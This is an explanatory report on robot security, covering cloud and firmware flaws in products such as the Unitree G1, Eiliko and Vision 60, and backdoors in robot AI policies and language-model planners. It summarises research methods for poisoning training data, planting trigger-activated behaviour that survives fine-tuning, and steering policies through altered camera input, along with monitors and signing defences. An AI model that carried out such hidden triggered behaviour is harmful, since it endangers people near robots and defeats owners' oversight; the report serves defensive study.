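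Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread with two G1s in one room. How far an infection would spread elsewhere depends mostly on how close together the robots are. If each infected robot infects R others on average, and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) robots including the first, or two if R is 0.5. R is probably close to zero for a robot in a private home. In a warehouse with dozens of G1s, R could be well above 1 and the infection could reach most of them, but it wouldn't spread beyond Bluetooth range unless somebody moved an infected robot to another site.

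Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stops the cloud from giving strangers more keys, but anyone who already has a key can still use it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the attack now requires either such a key or an account linked to the robot. Someone who sold a robot without unlinking it would still have such an account.

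The faults in the robot's own software needed a firmware update. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that the update should block the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) shows that the Bluetooth flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Laflamme praised Unitree's cooperation, a marked change from the year before.

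### Energize Lab's talking robots

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small companion robot that uses a large language model to talk to children and adults. In October 2026, The Verge reported that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet of 68,000 Eilikos. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation.

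Azdoufal could also change how a robot behaved, and demonstrated this on an Eiliko that a reporter had bought. After Azdoufal altered the robot's memory and how its language model responded, it told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

The evidence that an attacker could access data from the whole fleet is much stronger than the evidence that they could control every robot. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change every Eiliko at once. This is plausible if the same service stores all the robots' settings, but the published test covered one robot. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data.

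The altered robot still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car, so a parent who tested it with that question would have thought it was working properly. Its memory is separate from the language model's weights, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed the change, just as a checkpoint hash misses the wrong normalisation limits in Tai's experiments.

Eiliko can do little physical damage, but the same kind of access to a robot that plans its movements with a language model could change what the robot does as well as what it says.

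Earlier in the year, Azdoufal had found a similar problem in DJI's Romo vacuum that affected 7,000 units, according to Fortune (2026). The exposed data included live camera video, microphone audio and home maps, and DJI sent out automatic patches (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*).

### The Vision 60 and its operator

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. In July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, which describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. An attacker would have to get onto each robot's local network to exploit them, because they did not involve a shared cloud.

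The first flaw is a lack of authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) states that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) describes how a person with a modified app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected. The flaw in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) would let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control.

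Losing the connection is the most dangerous of these for bystanders, because the operator also loses any stop command that depends on it and would need another way to halt the robot.

INCIBE reported no fix in July, and its notice was unchanged when Modern Robotics & A.I. covered it on 4 December. An earlier INCIBE notice about the Vision 60 also listed no fix for flaws from 2025, one of which could let an attacker impersonate the robot's control station. Owners can reduce the risk by restricting who can join the robot's network, but they can't add the missing login themselves.

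### What the December database counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database on 2 December 2026. It lists flaws that researchers have already made public in robots, drones and related AI software. The group's first analysis covers records up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these counts:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
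| All records: attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records require an attacker to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably require the attacker to already have some access to the robot's computer, such as an ordinary user account.

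The 79.1% figure is weaker evidence about robots than it seems, because more than three-quarters of the records concern drones or AI software, and most flaws in ordinary software are also reachable over a network. The 65.5% figure is more informative because it covers only robots and excludes attacks that need a password or a user's mistake.

The low share of robot flaws fixed is the most worrying result, especially as the share for AI software was 90%. But a flaw with no recorded fix may still have been repaired, as the LeRobot case shows, so the true share of repaired robot flaws is probably higher than half.

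Robot makers have a poor record of responding to researchers. The security company IOActive (2026) describes tests of three robots, including a window cleaner that an attacker could make lose suction from 70 metres away. The testers contacted all three makers, and one, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". When IOActive contacted six makers in 2017, four replied, and two of those promised fixes that never came.

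The 31.8% safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, and the group stresses that it does not describe proven attacks. According to CTFtime, which lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind the group's hacking village work at a laboratory of VicOne, which also helped build the database. VicOne sells security products, so it has a commercial interest, but anyone can check the underlying records.

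The database also counts flaws rather than robots, so one record can describe a bug in a rare research arm or in half a million vacuums. Researchers also find more flaws in the machines they can afford. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that affordability is the main reason researchers concentrate on Unitree. One maker may therefore have a long list of flaws only because researchers can afford to take its robots apart.

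### One repair for every robot

A fault in a shared cloud can expose a whole fleet, but it is also easier to repair. SharkNinja fixed its vacuums by changing permissions on its own service, so owners didn't have to install anything. A fault in the robot's own software takes longer to remove because the new version has to reach every machine, including any that are switched off or offline.

| Fault | Where the repair was needed | When it came | What owners had to do |
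|---|---|---|---|
| Shark permissions | Cloud | About four months after the report | Nothing |
| Unitree G1 keys, 2026 | Cloud | About two months after the report | Nothing |
| Unitree G1 software, 2026 | Robot | 1 September, after the cloud repair | Make sure the robot has the new version |
| Unitree setup channel, 2025 | Robot | More than four months after the report | Make sure the robot has the new version |
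| Vision 60 control app | App and robot | None reported | Keep strangers off its network |

SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March, tokay0 published it on 13 July, and the company had fixed the fault by 20 July. Difficult engineering was therefore probably not the reason for the four-month delay. A company can make a central repair quickly once it decides to, but until then owners can only disconnect their robots.

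For most household robots, central control is still likely to be safer than leaving repairs to owners, many of whom never check for updates, provided the maker limits what one credential can do. If each robot requires its own authorisation, someone who takes apart a vacuum gains control of only that vacuum. Makers can also limit how many robots one account, including an employee's, can command per hour. With a limit of 100, an intruder detected after six hours would have reached at most 600 robots. Without a limit, one account at Shark might have reached more than 600,000.

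A limit like this would also delay urgent repairs. The maker could allow faster changes when two employees approve them, as a utility might for its PLC programs. Exempting commands that only stop the robots could let an intruder halt a whole fleet.

### The maker's power over robots it has sold

The access that makers use for repairs also lets them command, change or disable someone else's robot. An engineer named Harishankar discovered this with an iLife A11 vacuum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*. Harishankar noticed that the vacuum was constantly sending data to its manufacturer and blocked the servers that received it, but not the update servers. The vacuum kept working for a while and then would not turn on.

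Technicians at the service centre reset the robot's firmware, and it worked normally there, but it stopped again once it was back on the home network. Harishankar eventually found a record of a remote command to disable the robot, and got it running offline with custom hardware and software.

This account comes from one owner, Harishankar, who could not tell whether a person had sent the command or an automatic system had reacted to the missing data. Harishankar had not agreed to the shutdown and had no simple way to reverse it. Here it only disabled a vacuum, but a care robot that shut down while supporting someone could injure them.

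Makers have good reason to keep some power to disable robots, because a remote stop could prevent injuries if an intruder took control of a fleet or an update made robots move dangerously. A maker could limit this power to stopping the robot safely, tell the owner why it had used it, and let the owner restart the robot once the danger had passed. Disabling a robot because its owner has refused to share data has no such justification.

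Owners who block a maker's access to their robot may lose some of the functions they paid for. Mayoral-Vilches, who has found Unitree robots sending undisclosed data to servers in China, advises Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Isolation works only if the robot can run without the maker's servers, and a robot with a cloud-hosted policy can't. Buyers can ask which functions work offline and test them before relying on the robot. The test should last more than a day or two, since Harishankar's vacuum did not stop working immediately.

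## Policies that carry hidden behaviour

A policy can be dangerous because somebody tampered with its training, even if it comes from the robot's usual supplier over a secure connection and every hash matches the manifest. A digital signature doesn't protect against this, because it proves where a file came from but can't show how the policy will behave.

Robot companies usually start with another developer's base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on recordings of their own task. Some pay another company to do the fine-tuning. An attacker could slip altered recordings into the training data, publish a tampered base model, or work inside the company that does the fine-tuning. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, who says many robotics companies don't train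 their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

Researchers planted all the hidden behaviour described below in their own test models.

### What an acceptance test can see

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an object in view or a word in the instruction. Researchers judge a backdoor by how often the policy completes ordinary tasks without the trigger and how often the hidden behaviour appears with it. Both rates are high for an effective backdoor.

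A buyer doesn't know what triggers the hidden behaviour, so the acceptance test covers only ordinary tasks. If the trigger happens to appear in a share p of test runs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A trigger such as a type of mug that appears in one run in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs. Extra runs don't help if the trigger is a nonsense word that no tester would say, because p is then zero.

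The tester may not notice anything odd even if the mug appears. A policy that completes 95% of its tasks would fail about 15 of the 300 runs anyway, and the mug would add about three failures. Most testers would attribute all 18 to the policy's normal error rate.

### BadVLA

*BadVLA* (2025) introduced the first backdoor designed for VLAs. It assumes the attacker controls training and has full access to the model's design and weights, as a company hired to train the model would, but can't interfere with the robot afterwards. All the tests were in simulation, mostly with OpenVLA on LIBERO, the set of tasks that Nishio and Tai also used.

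The tests used a block of pixels, a mug and a stick as triggers. The tampered policies completed 93% to 100% of their tasks without a trigger, about the same as untampered policies, but 0% to 5% with a trigger in view.

The paper combines the two measures into one attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = min(1, (1 − T/T₀) × N/N₀)

On LIBERO's long tasks, with the pixel block as the trigger, the tampered policy succeeded 95.0% of the time on normal scenes and never when the trigger was present. An untampered policy succeeded 96.7% of the time in both conditions. The attack success rate was therefore 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

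Under this formula, any failed task counts as a success for the attacker. In the simulations, the arm started normally, then drifted off course and missed its grasp. The backdoor disrupted the task but didn't steer the arm toward a goal the attacker had picked. Such a failure could still hurt someone if the arm was carrying a hot pan.

### Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor

A backdoor in a base model can survive a buyer's fine-tuning on clean recordings. *BadVLA* retrained tampered policies on other groups of LIBERO tasks, and attack success afterwards ranged from 71% to 100%. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found much lower success rates for the same backdoor after fine-tuning, averaging 32% on OpenVLA and 45% on π0.5. It is unclear how durable the backdoor is, because the training set-ups differed and Zhou and colleagues were comparing it with a rival backdoor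 of their own. Even a 32% success rate would be far too high for a robot that works near people.

The attacker in the newer study can alter the base model before its release but never sees the buyer's data or training. The researchers put the hidden behaviour in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack's success rate in simulation still averaged 95% on OpenVLA and 86% on π0.5.

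Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a tampered model for a real Franka arm and report an average attack success of 80%, though this figure is less informative than the underlying success rates.

| Task on the real arm | Untampered policy | Tampered policy, no trigger | Tampered policy, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% |
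| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% |

The trigger cut average success from 28% to 5%, which is good evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and affect a physical arm. But a robot that fails about seven times in ten even without the trigger would not pass most acceptance tests, so the experiment doesn't show the same effect in a policy somebody would buy.

### Making a robot pursue another goal

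Other researchers have trained robots to do something specific when the trigger appears. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that produces a long sequence of movements chosen in advance, and tests it in simulation and on a real robot. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made four VLAs, including π0.5, carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice. They altered only 1% of the training recordings and tested the result on LIBERO. The method also depends on controlling how the model is trained, so someone who only contributed 1% of the recordings in a public dataset probably couldn't do the same.

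### MuTRAP and the toy hand

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), from Binghamton University, studied robots whose tasks are planned by a general-purpose language model on a central server. To adapt the model to kitchen work, for example, a developer trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that accompanies each request and steers the model's answers. The attacker supplies the training data or does the training, but can't change the central model or the robot's hardware. The attack also requires someone to include the trigger word in a later instruction.

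The central model is unchanged, so its hash would match even on a compromised robot. The robot's manifest therefore has to include the soft prompt.

The tests covered seven open models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. On ordinary instructions, the models scored 99.4% to 100% for keeping harmful steps out of their plans. With a trigger word, the plans contained 97.3% to 100% of the attacker's steps, which were to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. This score gives partial credit, so a plan with only the first two steps earns two-thirds. Even at the lowest score, at least 92% of the plans must have included the cut.

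They also ran plans for six household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, to see whether tampering had made five of the planners worse at ordinary work. Average success rose slightly for all five, from between 37% and 69% before tampering to between 45% and 71% after it, so an owner who compared average scores would have chosen the tampered version of each planner. The changes varied widely from task to task and may be due to chance.

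For the physical demonstration, the group used a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. They told the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. It put the apple on the cutting board and picked up the knife, as it would to slice the fruit, but then made the cutting motion on the hand. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026), whose headline makes the test sound more dangerous than it was, reports that the group presented this attack and a defence against it at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

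### Steering an unaltered policy

An outsider may also be able to steer a policy that nobody has tampered with. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) altered part of the camera image before it reached the policy. Using a keyboard, four researchers steered robots to targets they chose in 40 out of 40 attempts on each of four tasks, three simulated and one with a real wheeled robot. The researchers had full knowledge of each model and direct digital access to its camera stream, and they left testing physical patches placed in the scene to future work. When the interference stopped, the robot returned to normal behaviour. Inspecting the checkpoint would not reveal this attack, so the defence has to protect the camera data.

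### Checking plans before execution

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), the Binghamton group's defence, uses a second language model as a judge. Software first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then assesses one action at a time, using the earlier actions and an updated description of the room, and the robot stops if the judge labels an action harmful. The updates matter because throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put somebody's medicine in it.

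To test the judge, the researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand and inserted them into household plans from VirtualHome. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among harmless ones. They compared the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan and the full room description.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
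|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |

For these three judges, the step-by-step method caught few or no additional harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. Judging each action separately led them to flag harmless steps, such as walking towards a bin. Three weaker judges caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they saw the whole plan, and the step-by-step method helped them considerably.

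Owners might switch such a judge off if it raises too many false alarms. Assuming the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it saw the whole plan and 43% when it worked step by step. For a robot with 20 harmless jobs a day, that would mean one or two needless stops a day with whole-plan checking and eight or nine with step-by-step checking. All six judges are much weaker than today's best models, which would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer harmful plans.

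The judges most often missed plans that disposed of important items such as keys, wallets and phones, perhaps because throwing things away is an ordinary chore. The other categories were fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, and poisoning or contamination. None of the categories covers attacking a person with a tool, and Altaweel and colleagues did not test the judge on plans produced by *MuTRAP*. A step that reads "cut hand" should be easy to catch, but the published results don't confirm that the judge would catch it. In their demonstration on a real robot, the arm followed a harmful plan and threw away a medicine container. The demonstration shows why plans need checking, but it doesn't measure how well the defence works on a robot.

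This kind of check also requires a trustworthy judge, an accurate description of the room and a plan in words. A VLA that turns images directly into joint movements produces no such plan to check. If a language model correctly plans to cut an apple and a backdoored VLA carries out the cutting, the judge will approve the plan.

### Looking inside the network

Some defences for VLAs monitor the network while it runs. *TMT* (2026) learns the pattern of the network's internal activity during runs without a trigger, and raises an alarm when the activity departs from it. It was tested on *BadVLA* and two other published backdoors, GoBA and DropVLA. In simulation, TMT learned from three tasks and then monitored a tampered OpenVLA model on different tasks.

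| Backdoor | What the trigger causes | Triggered runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | The robot fails its task | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | The robot pursues another goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 74% | 0% |

A backdoor that makes the robot pursue a different goal is harder to detect because each movement can look normal. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that reduces attack success without retraining the policy. In a comparison in *TMT*, which presents a rival method, this defence caught every *BadVLA* run but only 18% of GoBA runs, and it flagged half of the harmless runs in the GoBA test. It might perform better in an independent comparison.

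The results for *TMT* also depend on an earlier detection, because one part of the detector gets its final settings only after the detector has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task. Without that part, it caught just 15% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. Even the full detector raised its DropVLA alarms an average of nearly six action chunks after the trigger appeared, and by then the gripper might have dropped whatever it was holding.

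In 30 runs of each of two new tasks on a real WidowX arm running π0.5 with the GoBA backdoor, the detector caught every triggered run and flagged no harmless ones. A simpler method that looked only at the robot's physical state did just as well, but it had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs in simulation, so the physical test was probably easy. Even so, runtime monitoring is the only defence in these studies with measured results against a backdoor on a physical robot.

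The evidence for inspecting stored weights is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the network's modules in simulation, and attack success fell only from 95% to 90%. Retraining worked better in *TMT*, where it raised task success with the trigger present from almost zero to 92–96% and changed success without the trigger by no more than 2.2 percentage points. However, the retraining used matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it can repair a backdoor only after someone has found the trigger.

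A customer whose robot gets its actions from a hosted service cannot use any of these methods, because they all require access to the neural network. The provider would have to run them and share the results.

### Data, suppliers and better tests

Controlling data and suppliers has not been tested directly on robots, but it is aimed at the access that every backdoor described here required. A buyer can ask which base model the supplier used, where the recordings came from and who did the training. Fine-tuning in-house removes one outside party but leaves the risk of a tampered base model.

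Reviewing the training recordings can help if a backdoor relies on examples of the robot doing the wrong task, since a reviewer can compare each recording with its instruction. The sample has to be large. If 1% of recordings are altered, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. This review wouldn't expose a supplier who tampers with the training process but leaves the recordings alone.

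Buyers can also learn more from acceptance tests by repeating a failed run with exactly the same objects, then removing the objects one at a time. A policy that normally succeeds 95% of the time should seldom fail the same task repeatedly, whereas the *BadVLA* policies failed almost every time their trigger was in view. This method can detect a trigger only if it appears during testing.

Testers can check a language-model planner without moving a robot by adding nonsense words to instructions and reading the resulting plans. Al Nahian and colleagues found that a model with ten triggers also produced harmful plans for 2.5% of inputs containing a wrong word. If each attempt were independent, 120 such inputs would have a 95% chance of exposing that model. They didn't report this rate for models with only two triggers, which might react to fewer wrong words.

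None of these checks is reliable enough for an owner to assume that a policy has no hidden behaviour. Speed and force limits enforced on the robot itself would apply whatever the policy had learned, though a robot holding a knife could still cut someone at low speed.

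## How a robot can check where its policy comes from

Testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, but a robot can at least check that it is running the policy somebody tested. It needs more than one check, because an intruder might replace the policy, the program that checks it, or the key that program relies on. When the policy stays on a remote server, the robot has no file to check, so it needs evidence about the server.

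### Signing the whole policy

A hash alone protects better against accidental corruption than against intruders, because someone who can replace a checkpoint on a download server can usually replace the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature solves this with two keys. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret, and every robot stores the matching public key to check the signature. If an intruder changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they also change the manifest, the signature no longer matches.

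OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard format from an industry group for open-source security, lists every file in a model with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. NVIDIA uses it so that customers can check a model's weights, configuration and other files together. On a robot, this check would catch the mix-up Tai studied, in which the right weights run with the wrong normalisation limits, but only if the developer includes the limits in the signed files. The format's section for custom fields is still unfinished, so settings that aren't already in a file, such as the control rate, have to go into a configuration file.

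*model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool for these bundles, verifies the signature first and then recomputes each file's hash. The robot should open the files only after both checks pass, since opening a pickle file can run an intruder's code. Loading a Safetensors file runs no code, because the file contains only blocks of numbers and a short header that gives each block's name, shape and position. The weights can still be harmful, though. Many models also come with Python code that builds the network, and the manifest has to cover that code too.

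Hashing a large policy takes time. DreamZero's 14 billion weights fill 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would need about half a minute. That delay is acceptable for an update while the robot stands still, but a robot that switches policies mid-task has to check both policies in advance and keep them where other programs can't alter them.

### Protecting the program that does the checking

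An intruder with full control of the robot's computer could edit the checking program to accept everything, or replace the stored public key with their own. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) describes a prototype in which two satellite computers exchange signed commands. Each computer kept the ground station's public key in an ordinary file, which anyone with administrator rights could replace. The paper names authenticated boot, also called secure boot, as the defence.

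Secure boot starts from the hash of a public key, which the robot's maker permanently stores in the processor so that an intruder can't rewrite it. When the robot powers on, code in read-only memory uses that key to check the first program it loads. That program checks the operating system, which then checks the policy-checking program and its keys. If a check fails, the robot either doesn't start or loads a recovery program.

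These checks run only when software loads. The flaws Laflamme reported in the Unitree G1 gave control of a computer that was already running, so secure boot alone would not have prevented the takeover. Secure boot would limit how long such a takeover lasts, because a restart clears changes held in memory and the robot would then reject altered system files. The processor also needs a record of the oldest operating system version it may load, or an intruder could reinstall an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw.

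### An update system that can lose some keys

If one key signs everything, anyone who steals it can send any policy to the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), a public specification that grew out of research on flaws in Linux software updates, divides the signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
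| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every current targets list | Offline if possible |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online, because a server signs it automatically |

Any role can require several signatures. Suppose the targets role has three keys and needs two of them, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets two is about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single key. The thefts aren't independent if all three keys are kept in the same safe, because one break-in could expose them all. Requiring all three keys would protect better against theft, but the maker could no longer sign updates after losing any one of them. If each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 5.9%.

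Suppose a robot is running policy version 9. Version 7 had a fault that made the arm overshoot, and an intruder who controls the download server has kept version 7's files and their genuine signatures. For simplicity, the targets list has the same version number as the policy.

1. The intruder sends all the old files. The robot has stored the number of the newest timestamp it has accepted, and it rejects the old one because its number is lower.
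2. The intruder steals the timestamp key, which is the most exposed, and signs a new timestamp that points to the old snapshot. The robot rejects the snapshot because its number is lower than the stored one.
3. The intruder steals the snapshot key too and signs a new snapshot that lists version 7. The robot has already accepted version 9 of the targets list, so it refuses again.

Only someone with enough targets keys could sign a new list that makes the robot install version 7.

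The intruder could instead withhold every update, perhaps to keep the fleet on version 9 after the maker has released version 10 to fix a flaw. All the files the robot receives are then genuine and its stored numbers match. The robot can still detect this from the timestamp, which a server re-signs often and which expires quickly, as The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains. If each timestamp lasts a day and the robot received its last one at nine on Monday, it can tell by nine on Tuesday that its information is out of date.

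A robot that stops receiving updates can't tell whether an intruder or a broken router is responsible, and TUF leaves the response to whoever builds the product. It is more sensible for the robot to keep running version 9, alert the owner, and slow down if the problem lasts for weeks than to stop at once. If robots stopped whenever updates failed, anyone who could block updates could stop the fleet.

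The robot also needs a correct clock. If an intruder set the clock back to Monday, the expired timestamp would look valid again. Uptane's *best practices* therefore advise giving a vehicle's control unit a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on. A robot can also store the latest time it has accepted and reject any earlier time.

Refusing old versions makes recovery harder. If version 9 of the signed manifest is faulty, the maker can publish version 10 with the old checkpoint in it. An owner who keeps a checkpoint offline in case the maker's cloud fails can't publish a new manifest, so the robot would reject the backup. The maker could avoid this by naming one approved fallback in each manifest and letting the owner select it with a physical switch on the robot.

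### Two repositories for a fleet

Robots in a fleet often need different policies. A maker may want to test a new policy on fifty robots first, or give each customer its own fine-tuned model. A server that assigns policies automatically needs a signing key kept online, which an intruder on the server could use.

The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems let carmakers either customise updates on demand or withstand a break-in, but not both. Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, addresses this by using two repositories. The image repository has offline keys and lists every approved update for every control unit. The director repository has online keys and selects which updates each vehicle should install. The vehicle installs an update only if the information from both repositories agrees.

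An intruder who took over the director could misassign existing updates but couldn't add new ones. A bad assignment can still be dangerous, because a policy approved for a longer arm could make a shorter one move wrongly. The offline list therefore has to record which hardware each policy fits, and the robot has to check that record. The director also helps when a signed update turns out to be faulty, because the maker can immediately stop assigning it without taking the offline keys out of storage.

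Robots, like cars, contain many small computers. In Uptane, a primary unit downloads and verifies updates for all of a car's computers, and each secondary unit verifies its own update before installing it. With the same arrangement, a robot's motor controller could reject bad firmware even after an intruder had taken over the main computer.

### Replacing stolen keys

If an intruder steals fewer root keys than are needed to approve a new root list, the maker can replace the stolen keys over the network. According to FINOS's *tool release metadata*, documentation from a finance-industry software foundation, a device that trusts root list N accepts only list N + 1 next, and the new list needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old list's rules and its own. A robot that has been in storage for two years must therefore go through every list it missed, in order.

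This method fails if attackers steal enough root keys, because they can then sign a new list too. In that case, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have installed malware on the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. A robot maker might have to visit every machine to recover.

Special hardware can make keys harder to copy. In the satellite prototype, a circuit created the private key and never released it, and an attack program with administrator rights found no trace of the key. But the same program could have used the circuit to sign arbitrary messages. El-Hadedy and Hwu suggest putting a rate limit and the message counter inside the circuit, which would restrict this misuse but not end it.

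### When the policy never reaches the robot

A robot that uses a hosted service such as Physical Intelligence's can confirm through TLS that it has reached the right company's server, but not which policy is running there. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Sharif points out that signing a model's files doesn't cover what the model produces. According to the draft, no production system signs each output and ties it to a particular model version.

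Attestation, a signed statement by a computer's hardware about which software it is running, can provide part of the missing evidence. A robot could use it in five steps:

1. The robot sends the server a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The server's processor supplies a measurement, which is a hash of the program and data it loaded into a protected area of memory.
3. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the challenge and a public key that the program created inside the protected area.
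4. The robot checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurement with the one in the approved manifest.
5. From then on, the robot accepts only actions signed with the matching private key.

The challenge prevents the server from reusing an old report. The key prevents it from attesting one machine and sending actions from another.

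The measurement must cover the policy as well as the server software. LeRobot's server loads whichever checkpoint the client names, so a measurement of the server software alone would stay the same after a runtime swap. The server must also discard its key and attest again whenever it loads a new policy. A provider that silently rerouted requests to a new model, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, would then fail the robot's check. This protects the owner, but robots would stop working if the provider changed models before publishing a new manifest.

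Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a system of this kind for regulators who need to check how a company's AI agents behave without seeing the model's weights. It runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics cards that can run a program in a protected area, isolated from the computer's operator. The hardware took 3.2 to 4.7 milliseconds to produce an attestation, and signing inside the protected area took about 0.1 milliseconds. The system hashes the model's weights once, in advance. In earlier benchmarks they cite, running a model inside a protected area added less than 7% to its running time. For a policy that needs 60 milliseconds to produce a chunk, that would add at most about 4 milliseconds.

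Researchers have found ways around this isolation. A host that controls the rest of the machine can sometimes infer secrets from memory access patterns or timing. Researchers have also read secrets by attaching hardware between the processor and its memory. Anyone who obtains the key that signs attestations can forge a report for any policy. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access, and say their guarantees will apply once manufacturers have defences against the recent memory attacks.

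This exclusion matters because a dishonest host has physical access to its own servers. Attestation is therefore much better evidence against tampering by an intruder from the internet, or an employee who can only log in remotely, than against tampering by the company that owns the data centre. A customer can reduce the risk by choosing a policy developer that rents its servers from a separate cloud company, since the developer would then need that company's help to tamper with the hardware.

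### Signing each chunk of actions

After attestation, every action chunk still needs proof that it came from the attested program. A signed message to a robot could contain these fields:

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The actions and the hash of the manifest | Someone changes the actions, or another policy produces them |
| The robot's identity | A chunk meant for one robot reaches another |
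| A sequence number | Someone sends a genuine chunk twice |
| The random number from the robot's latest observation | The server answers an old picture |
| An expiry time | Someone delays a genuine chunk until the scene has changed |

If the robot has accepted message 1,041, it rejects a second copy of 1,041. If 1,043 arrives next, the robot can use it but must then reject 1,042 when it arrives. The robot should measure the expiry time on its own clock.

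*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses similar fields in signed missions for robots whose plans come from a language model. It also requires a fixed way of turning each mission into bytes, so that the signer and the robot can't read the same message differently. Action chunks need a fixed encoding for the same reason.

These signatures have to fit into a control loop that starts a new movement every 20 milliseconds. The measurements below are mostly for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

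| Step | Computer | Time | Share of 20 ms | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a signature | Small Linux computer, one core | 0.37 ms | 2% | El-Hadedy and Hwu |
| Create a signature | The same computer under load | 0.94 ms typically, 99% within 3.9 ms | 5% to 20% | El-Hadedy and Hwu |
| Sign a record after attestation (other algorithm) | Server | 0.1 ms | 0.5% | Duddu and colleagues |
| Produce a hardware attestation | Server | 3.2 to 4.7 ms | 16% to 24% | Duddu and colleagues |

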